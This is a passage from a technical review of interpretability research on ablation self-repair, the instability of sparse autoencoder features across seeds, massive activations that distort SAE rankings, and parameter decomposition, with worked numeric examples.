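The amount of rescaling depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the estimate as evidence that the mechanism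 exists, not as a precise measurement.

They traced another part of self-repair to individual neurons that perform erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, the self-repair is 0.7x, even though no other part now performs the head's function.

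A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the last MLP has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the selected cases a single neuron offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. Different neurons do this on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda selected the strongest neurons separately for each token, which will produce some large values by chance. They also found that many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and that these changes largely cancelled out.

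A more speculative explanation for the remaining self-repair is the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many layers can do similar tasks, each improving on the prediction so far. An early head that does a task would also write a signal that the task is done. If researchers removed that head, the signal would be missing, and a later head with the same ability would do the task.

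Some evidence from GPT-2 fits this idea. The backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so they aren't merely spares. They also began copying names on the indirect object task when they received the activation that the main name movers normally receive. However, Rushing and Nanda note that the network doesn't seem to compensate when heads that detect repeated patterns are removed, so the idea probably applies only to some tasks.

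### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later parts of a network always respond in proportion to an earlier signal, so ablation changes the strength of that signal but not how the later parts respond to it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether factual statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it claimed. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

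Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between them. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The intact network has a dose of +1. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.

If the two activations are 6 and 2, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/4 = −2. Instead of deleting the neuron's information, the ablation inserts the opposite information at twice its natural strength. Mean ablation with a dataset average of 5 gives a dose of +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. For another pair of statements with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same average gives a dose of +5. In the real data, mean ablation gave doses near zero on average, but their magnitude reached 5.1 for individual pairs.

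Ahmad and colleagues next measured what later directions contributed at each dose. Most of these were single neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, as an SAE feature does. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement under the matching intervention. The contribution is the resulting fall in the margin for the correct verdict, measured in logits. It is positive if the direction supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. They propose that

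contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is a direction's contribution when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and γ is the strength of the direction's response to the core. A direction with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.78 on true statements and a γ of −1.16. Its predicted contribution in the intact model is −1.78 − 1.16 = −2.94, so it pushes the model strongly away from the correct verdict. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured contributions.

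| Dose | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 (opposite verdict) | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| −7 | 6.36 | 4.08 |

The formula predicts that removing the core's signal, by setting the dose to 0, would raise this neuron's contribution by 1.16 logits. The neuron would still oppose the correct verdict by 1.78 logits, but less strongly than before, which would look like compensation.

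Across the four models, 81 directions came after a core neuron and could respond to it. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to contributions measured at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on contributions measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in these new measurements, depending on the model.

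This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is a straight line. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would predict the response fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new responses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. Ahmad and colleagues therefore treat the line as an approximation and certify it only for doses between −1 and +1. The table shows how far off the line can be at larger doses.

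The study covers one true-or-false task and measures the output at a single position. Ahmad and colleagues also picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't show how common counterweights are in general.

Their analysis of the weights suggests that γ reflects how the network is built. It tended to be larger in magnitude for directions whose input weights align with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment correlated just as strongly with the direction's contribution in the intact network, so it may not predict the slope in particular. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure, because moving a neuron to its partner's value may not shrink the activation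 the way deleting a head usually does.

### The dose test on the GPT-2 circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. They varied the dose on two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had a slope of −0.886, seven times the size of the next largest. Callum McDougall and colleagues had earlier shown that this head suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers write the right name less strongly.

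Two of the other heads hardly responded. One had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues included the strongest head in the core. All ten heads had reliable slopes under the measuring convention from their main experiments.

The backup heads that most resemble name movers responded least. Wang and colleagues had found four such heads, and the test could be applied to three of them. Two had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and the third had a slope of −0.018. Ahmad and colleagues disabled only two of the three name movers, so these heads might respond more if all three were disabled.

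### A backup or an opponent that relaxes

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup in GPT-2 is the release of a response that was already active in the intact model. But a negative slope γ doesn't show that a head was opposing the answer. A backup that contributes 0.7 − 0.7λ has a γ of −0.7 and follows the formula exactly, yet it contributes nothing in the intact network, where λ is 1. The contribution before any intervention, own + γ, distinguishes the two cases, because it is negative for an opponent and about zero for a dormant backup. For the Qwen neuron it is −2.94, so that neuron is an opponent.

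One of the seven GPT-2 heads with a negative slope is the third name mover, which writes the correct name in the intact network. It is a counterweight in the sense that it contributes more when the other name movers contribute less, but it doesn't oppose that name.

Two small networks show which experiments can distinguish a part that backs up another from one that opposes it. In both, part A adds 1 to the output. In the backup network, part B adds nothing while A is working and 0.7 once A is removed. In the opponent network, B subtracts 0.7 while A is working and nothing once A is removed, and other parts add a constant 0.7.

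| Intervention | Output with a backup | Output with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | 0 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1.7 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0.7 |

The usual measurements of self-repair can't distinguish the two networks. In both, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.3, so the self-repair is 0.7. Holding B at its original value shows that B's response causes the repair, but the result is the same in both networks. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove B, first with A in place and then with A removed. Removing a backup lowers the output only when A is gone, whereas removing an opponent raises the output only while A is working.

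Gong and colleagues built a search method on this comparison. They give each head u a score for how much its ablation effect grows once a chosen set of heads has been removed:

score = size of u's effect after the set is removed − size of u's effect in the intact network

They measure the size of an effect with δᵀFδ, the quantity in the earlier approximation of the KL divergence. In the example, B's score is positive in the backup network and negative in the opponent network. They also prove that any score computed for one part at a time in the intact network can be the same for a perfectly dormant backup as for an irrelevant part.

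They tested the method by removing GPT-2 small's three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact network alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

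The comparison somewhat favours Gong and colleagues' method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by measuring heads after removing the name movers. It also tests only whether the backups rank high, and a head with a small effect can rank high if most other heads have even smaller effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the heads they had found at their original outputs, the logit difference dropped sharply. The heads' response therefore matters, but relaxing opponents would also pass this test, which is the third in the table.

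The evidence from GPT-2 small is compatible with both mechanisms. Ahmad and colleagues measured the largest single response in a head that opposes the answer. But genuine backups would produce the growing effects that Gong and colleagues observed. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out parts that are inactive in the intact model and switch on after an ablation. A part can also change roles. For example, a negative name mover began to favour the right name after Wang and colleagues removed the main heads.

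### Which part is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation. In the backup network, A produces the output and B would contribute only if A were removed, so this is a case of preemption. A's direct effect of 1 correctly measures its contribution, which an ordinary ablation underestimates at 0.3.

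In the opponent network, the direct effect overstates A's importance. Whenever A adds 1, B subtracts 0.7, so A raises the final output by only 0.3, which is exactly what an ordinary ablation measures. B was already cancelling the other 0.7 before the ablation, so it is misleading to say that self-repair hid part of A's importance. If most self-repair consists of components like B cancelling less when the component they oppose is ablated, ablations underestimate importance less often than comparisons with direct effects suggest, provided that the replacement value changes the ablated component's output by a reasonable amount.

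Rushing and Nanda give another reason not to dismiss ablation results. The only decision in a circuit search is whether to include each part, and a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a part's importance often won't change the decision. The exceptions are parts whose removal the network compensates for almost perfectly and parts close to the cut-off, especially if the network compensates more for some parts than for others.

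The answer also depends on the purpose. An explanation of how the model normally reaches an answer can leave out a dormant backup, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour must also remove the backup, because the backup network's output stays at 0.7 until both parts are gone. In the opponent network, removing B as well as A achieves nothing, and removing B alone makes the behaviour stronger. Ahmad and colleagues suggest, so far without evidence, that released counterweights might also explain why some behaviours, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests, partly return after researchers try to delete them.

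## Is the redundancy in the network or in the dictionary?

Backup heads and opposing parts exist in the network however researchers describe its activations. But different sets of SAE features might describe the same activations equally well. Suppose a model's activations at some layer are spread evenly around a circle. Two perpendicular directions and their opposites can describe every point on the circle, and so can the same four directions after any rotation. Two SAEs could therefore learn different features with equal error. The effect of ablating one SAE's features would then depend partly on the network and partly on which set that SAE happened to learn.

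Zeroing a feature subtracts its vector from the reconstruction and leaves the other features' values unchanged, so redundant features in the same SAE don't act as backups for each other. But the choice of dictionary can make a feature look much more or much less important than the direction it describes.

### Splitting and absorption

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe feature splitting, a known way in which dictionaries differ. Several specific features in a large dictionary replace one feature from a small dictionary. Suppose a small SAE has a single punctuation feature that is active on 10% of tokens, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.1 nats on each of them. Its average effect over all tokens is 0.01 nats. If a larger SAE instead has ten features for different punctuation marks, each active on 1% of tokens, each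 has an average effect of only 0.001 nats, although the network is the same. A researcher who keeps only features with an average effect above 0.005 nats would keep the single feature but discard all ten.

In feature absorption, a general feature stays off on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature represents them instead. In Paulo and Belrose's example, an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion", and the general feature may stay off at "lion". Sparsity encourages this. Suppose the activation at "lion" is l + n, where l is the direction for the first letter, n is the direction for the animal, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE can reconstruct this activation with two features at a value of 1 each, or with one feature along l + n at a value of about 1.41. The second option is sparser and makes the usual penalty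 smaller. But if the SAE uses the single feature, ablating the first-letter feature at "lion" changes nothing, because it is already off, even if the network relies on l to spell the word.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested how much a dictionary depends on its random starting point. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

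A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, so the rule is fairly lenient, though random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1. Training more SAEs continued to reveal new features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because it was striking. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but an interpretable feature may still be missing from another training run.

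They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. However, the amount of disagreement depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with ReLU and a penalty on feature values shared more features than TopK SAEs did, which helps explain why Braun and colleagues found similar features across seeds in their standard SAEs.

Training on more data helps up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference under a strict rule rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's after 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score does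 not show that the features have stopped changing. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same features if certain conditions hold. One of these is identifiability, meaning that every best solution of the training problem contains the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, SAEs can learn different ones however much data they are trained on.

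### Unstable features in a shared subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. This is far more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, allowed several features to share a match, and studied the residual stream of a different model.

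The unstable features mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random samples of both kinds, taking four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. Written descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable features did, and mentioned phrases less often.

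The unstable share fell as training lengthened from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but it levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE mattered more, as the following GPT-2 results show.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
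| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether unstable features from different runs lie in the same region of activation space. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features of one SAE fill about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable features described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. This suggests that SAEs from different runs cover the same region but divide it differently.

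Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to show that this can happen. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe a plane. They point out that this is one way for instability to arise, and that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

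A later result fits the picture of the plane less well. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single training run which features would reappear in other runs. Their best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Combining crowding with five other simple measurements raised this to 87%, while activation frequency alone gave only 61%.

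Lim and colleagues had instead expected crowded features to be less stable, because every seed would have to find an isolated direction, whereas an SAE would be free to rotate its features in a crowded region. Twenty directions in one plane are necessarily crowded, so crowded features should also be less stable if planes like the artificial one caused most instability.

A crowded feature could also pass the similarity test by luck, because another run is likely to have some feature nearby. Lim and colleagues therefore compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, and it was highest for the most crowded features. For the second-best match, the median correlation was at most 0.03. The matches are therefore genuine, which Lim and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that a stable feature is matched by an arbitrary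 direction in a shared subspace. But Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation mainly concerns features that have no match, and these could still share a region because 450 or more dimensions leave plenty of room for directions that are far apart.

### Removing half of a cancelling pair

Depending on the dictionary, an ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the signal the features describe. Suppose a network's activation is the signal (10, 0). An SAE can rebuild it with one feature, (1, 0), at a value of 10, or with two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), at a value of 8.33 each. Once scaled, the two features' first coordinates add up to 10, and their second coordinates, 6.67 and −6.67, cancel.

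Both reconstructions are exact. But removing one of the two features breaks the cancellation.

| Features removed | Error along the signal | Error across it |
|---|---|---|
| The single feature (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| One of the pair | 5 | 6.67 |
| Both of the pair | 10 | 0 |

Removing one feature of the pair takes away half the signal and leaves an error of 6.67 in a direction where the signal had no component. If the network is sensitive to that direction, the ablation may damage its performance a lot, and the researcher will conclude that the feature is important. Removing both features leaves no error in that direction.

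The problem gets worse when the features point further away from the signal. If each has a similarity of only 0.1 with it, both need a value of 50. Removing one still takes away half the signal, but leaves an error of almost 50 perpendicular to it. This is about five times the error from removing both, so the feature least similar to the signal can do the most damage when removed.

The pair is also arbitrary. With a third dimension available, training with another seed could produce (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which rebuild (10, 0, 0) just as well. The similarity between a feature of this pair and one of the original pair is 0.36, so none of the four would count as shared. The training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't favour any of these solutions if two features can be active. A penalty on feature values favours the single feature, because it needs a total value of 10 and either pair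 needs 16.7.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which reported the 99.96% score for Qwen-2.5-7B, argues that this happens in real models. In the middle layers of the ten models it covers, the activations' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. This component comes from the enormous coordinates described earlier, which occur at a few tokens, often the first in the text. Earlier work linked these values to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention whatever the text is about.

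For each model, the researchers trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features, usually from five seeds. They ranked features by how much zero-ablating each one increased the loss, and again counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to one in another seed's SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another seed's SAE, whereas about 27 of 50 features picked at random would have had none. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models showed nearly the same pattern, so the features that seemed to matter most were the least reproducible.

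The reversal affects only the very top of the ranking, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% were shared, compared with 47% for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, in which a few dozen unusual ones may have had little visible effect. They also trained their SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 5 million, and those SAEs may have had fewer unusual features.

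The unmatched features at the top of the ranking tend to point partly along the dominant direction. The paper calls them tiles, and each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its live features. At most 2.6% of tiles were shared between seeds, but the combined effect of ablating the tiles was up to 66 times what you would expect from their number. Some models also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction, like (1, 0) in the example, and these reappeared in every run.

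To find out why removing a tile did so much damage, the researchers took the vector that each of the top 50 features adds to the reconstruction and split it into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. They then removed each part separately. In GPT-2, removing only the perpendicular part reproduced 97.5% of the damage.

That result alone does not show a broken cancellation. An ordinary feature unrelated to the dominant direction is nearly perpendicular to it, so removing the feature's perpendicular part removes nearly the whole feature. In the two Gemma-2 models, where the top features are mostly ordinary, the same test gave about 106%. The appendix has better evidence from Qwen-2.5-7B, where the researchers also removed all 50 features together. The table gives the increase in loss in nats.

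| What they removed | Whole features | Part along the direction | Part across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All 50 together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Individually, the features did almost all their damage through their components perpendicular to the dominant direction. Together, they did most of it through their components along that direction, as expected if the perpendicular components mostly cancel. Direct measurement also showed this cancellation in Qwen, where the squared lengths of the perpendicular components in a larger group of such features added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. In Gemma-2-9B the ratio was 1.9, and for random sets of features it was about 1.

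The dominant direction itself does matter. Fixing it at its average value raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. Using a separate average for each position in the text barely changed GPT-2's loss. Braun and colleagues similarly found that swapping a nearly identical direction between texts had almost no effect after the first position. GPT-2 seems to depend on a fixed signal at the start of the text, which each SAE represents with a different set of features.

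### The formula behind the 99.96%

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. Let w be its share of the total variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then a weighted average:

total FVU = w · (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) · (FVU outside it)

SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, which gives

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

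In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the total FVU is 0.037%. Dividing 0.037% by the remaining 0.112% gives the 33% mentioned earlier. In GPT-2, w is 96.9% and the total FVU is 0.44%, so the same calculation gives 14%.

Most public SAEs avoid the worst of this because their developers normalise the activations or leave out extreme ones. For the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU, but for Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total. The researchers did not report seed comparisons for these collections, so it is unclear how many of their top-ranked features are tiles.

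### Two repairs

The first fix adds a small penalty on feature values to the TopK loss, which should favour features that point straight along the dominant direction. In GPT-2, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

The penalty therefore made the top features reproducible, but not quite in the way the two-feature example suggests. The number of features pointing partly along the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300 instead of falling, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50, but different seeds now found mostly the same ones. The strength of the penalty also needs careful tuning, because in a separate set of GPT-2 runs the same setting switched off nearly every feature.

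The second repair removes the dominant component from the activations before training and adds it back to the SAE's output afterwards. The model still receives the signal it needs, but the SAE no longer has to represent it. In the models with the problem, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The repair also freed SAE capacity for everything else. On the tokens with enormous activations, the standard SAEs in three models had used about 63 of their 64 active features for the dominant direction. In Qwen, the repair reduced the error outside that direction by 34% and the loss increase from inserting the SAE by 44%. In most of the other models, these reductions were below 5% and 11%, respectively.

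Researchers with an existing SAE can leave it unchanged and exclude from the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction. This excluded at most 4% of live features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 were shared. In GPT-2, the average effect of removing a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, which suggests how much the cancelling features had inflated the effects in the original ranking.

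Changing the ablation can have a similar effect. Ignoring the loss at the first position of each text raised the shared portion of GPT-2's top 50 from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. Replacing a feature's active values with other active values of that feature, instead of with zero, raised it to 83%. But the same replacement raised it to only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so zero ablation is not the whole cause of the low overlap.

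The researchers also tested whether the corrected rankings were more useful. They tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by picking five of its top 50 features and copying in their values from a sentence with a singular or plural subject. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they dropped the features that point along the dominant direction, it worked in a modest 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively.

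The effect is absent in some settings. The dominant direction accounts for roughly 70% to 78% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 features, respectively, were shared without any repair. The verb test worked in about 64% of cases in Gemma-2-2B, with or without the repair. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% were shared. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on feature values shared at least 95% in all eight models tested. The problem therefore requires both a very dominant direction and a training loss that does not penalize cancelling features.

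### A property of the feature or of the subspace?

In the two-number example, the importance of the direction (1, 0) doesn't depend on the dictionary. Removing everything an SAE encodes about the signal leaves an error of 10, whether the SAE uses one feature or two. But the importance of (0.6, 0.8) depends on which feature it is paired with. An effect that changes between equally good dictionaries can't be a property of the network alone.

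This is an argument for measuring the importance of subspaces, for example by jointly removing all the features that describe one signal. Joint removal can also help to distinguish redundancy in the dictionary from a backup in the network. Removing GPT-2's name movers and their backups together did more damage than the sum of the separate effects. Removing a cancelling pair together can do much less damage than that sum. In the case where each feature has a similarity of 0.1 with the signal, removing both leaves a squared error of 100, while removing either one leaves about 2,500. The comparison isn't conclusive, because removing both inputs of an AND gate also does less damage than the separate effects combined.

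The disadvantage of subspaces is that large ones provide little evidence. GPT-2's unstable features fill at least 450 of its 768 dimensions, and, as in the BERT experiments, removing that many would probably damage the model whatever they contained. Two large subspaces also overlap substantially by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared the subspaces spanned by features that lean towards the dominant direction in different runs. On a scale where 1 means that one subspace contains the other, GPT-2's subspaces scored 0.68, against 0.59 for random subspaces of the same size. In Qwen, where the group of features was much smaller, the corresponding scores were 0.36 and 0.04. The overlap between runs is above chance in both models, but far above it only in Qwen.

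### Is a stable feature a used feature?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry more of the information needed for prediction. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the model learned, which a plausible description alone does not show.

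But a feature can be stable without being used. In the earlier (u, v) example, an SAE would find the high-variance direction u with every seed, even though the network ignores it. Stability also depends heavily on the type of SAE. On the same layer of GPT-2, 81% of features were stable with ReLU and a penalty, and 52% with TopK at similar sparsity, although the network used its activations in the same way in both cases.

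An unstable feature can also describe something the network needs, as the tiles do. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. Some of those features drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

Lim and colleagues note that matched features respond to the same text but might still play different causal roles. The verb experiment provides a limited test of this. The researchers took the features that switched the verb in one SAE, found their closest matches in an SAE trained from another seed, and repeated the intervention with those. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was 31.9% with both sets of features. But the matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.96, so changing them by similar amounts was bound to have nearly the same effect on the model.

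## Can a network be split so that unneeded parts are removable in any combination?

The importance of an SAE feature depends partly on the dictionary it comes from. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that must add up to the original weights. Its training also includes ablation. On each input, wholly or partly removing any combination of the parts the network doesn't need should leave the output unchanged.

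### Splitting the weights

Each layer of a network multiplies an input x by one or more weight matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each part takes the dot product of x with its vector v and adds that multiple of its vector u to the output. The matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An earlier method by the same group stored as many numbers for each part as the whole network has weights, which took too much memory for all but tiny models.

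A second network, trained alongside the parts, gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies every part by a mask m that can lie anywhere between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1

A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The network's output should stay close to the original for every allowed combination of strengths. Giving every part an importance of 1 would meet this requirement, so training also penalises the sum of gᵖ over all parts, where g is a part's importance and p is a positive number. Another loss term keeps the sum of the parts close to W.

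*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which develops the method further, points out that working on weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. But setting a mask to zero is still a form of zero ablation, so the method can count a part as important because it supplies a roughly constant signal. In one circuit for closing brackets, removing all but one of the last attention layer's output parts lowered the probability of the correct bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining part essentially destroyed the model's performance, probably because that part sets the typical size of the activations.

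### Parts that cancel, and parts that can replace each other

Suppose part A adds 5 to a logit on some input and part B subtracts 5. With masks, they contribute 5m_A − 5m_B in total. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only B raises the logit by 5. Since each mask can take any value between its part's importance g and 1, the output is guaranteed to stay the same only if both parts have an importance of 1. If only the case where every mask equals g were tested in training, both parts could be given an importance of 0.

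Cancelling pairs of SAE features can be artifacts of the dictionary, but the penalty on g discourages such artifacts in the decomposition. If parts A and B read the same direction and write opposite ones, their matrices sum to zero, so the decomposition can omit both. This reduces the penalty by 2 on every input where both would have counted as important. Parts that read different directions and cancel only on some inputs can't be omitted this way.

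The result is different for redundant parts, such as those in the earlier OR gate. When both inputs are present, the gate's output is min(m_A + m_B, 1). This is lowest when the masks are at their minimum values, g_A and g_B, so the output stays at 1 if g_A + g_B is at least 1. The table gives the penalty for three ways of meeting this condition.

| Importance of A and B | Penalty with p = 2 | Penalty with p = 0.4 |
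|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, the penalty favours sharing the importance equally between two parts, but once p falls below 1, it favours keeping one part and giving the other an importance of 0. This penalty doesn't determine which part to keep.

The same problem arises if B is a perfect backup that contributes only what A fails to supply. The output is then

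m_A + m_B(1 − m_A) = 1 − (1 − m_A)(1 − m_B)

This stays at 1 for all allowed masks only if A or B has an importance of 1. The loss is therefore the same whether training marks A or B as important, even though A alone produces the output in the intact network.

A second penalty in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* can make the importances of redundant parts more misleading still. It discourages a single part from serving two unrelated purposes by making frequent importance slightly more expensive. If a part has an importance of 1 at s positions in a batch and 0 elsewhere, its two penalties together are proportional to

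s + ½ · s · log₂(1 + s)

One part that is important at 1,000 positions incurs a penalty of 5,984, while two parts that are each important at 500 positions incur a total of 5,484. If two redundant parts, A and B, are always active, the penalty is therefore lowest when A is marked as important on half the inputs and B on the other half. The two parts would then appear to specialise in different inputs even though they don't.

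These consequences follow from the formulas, but it is unclear how often they occur in practice. The paper's discussion of robustness and limitations doesn't consider redundant parts. For each input, the method aims to find a set of parts that is enough to produce the output, whatever happens to the others. A part can have an importance of 0 either because the network doesn't use it or because another part can replace it.

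### Random and adversarial masks

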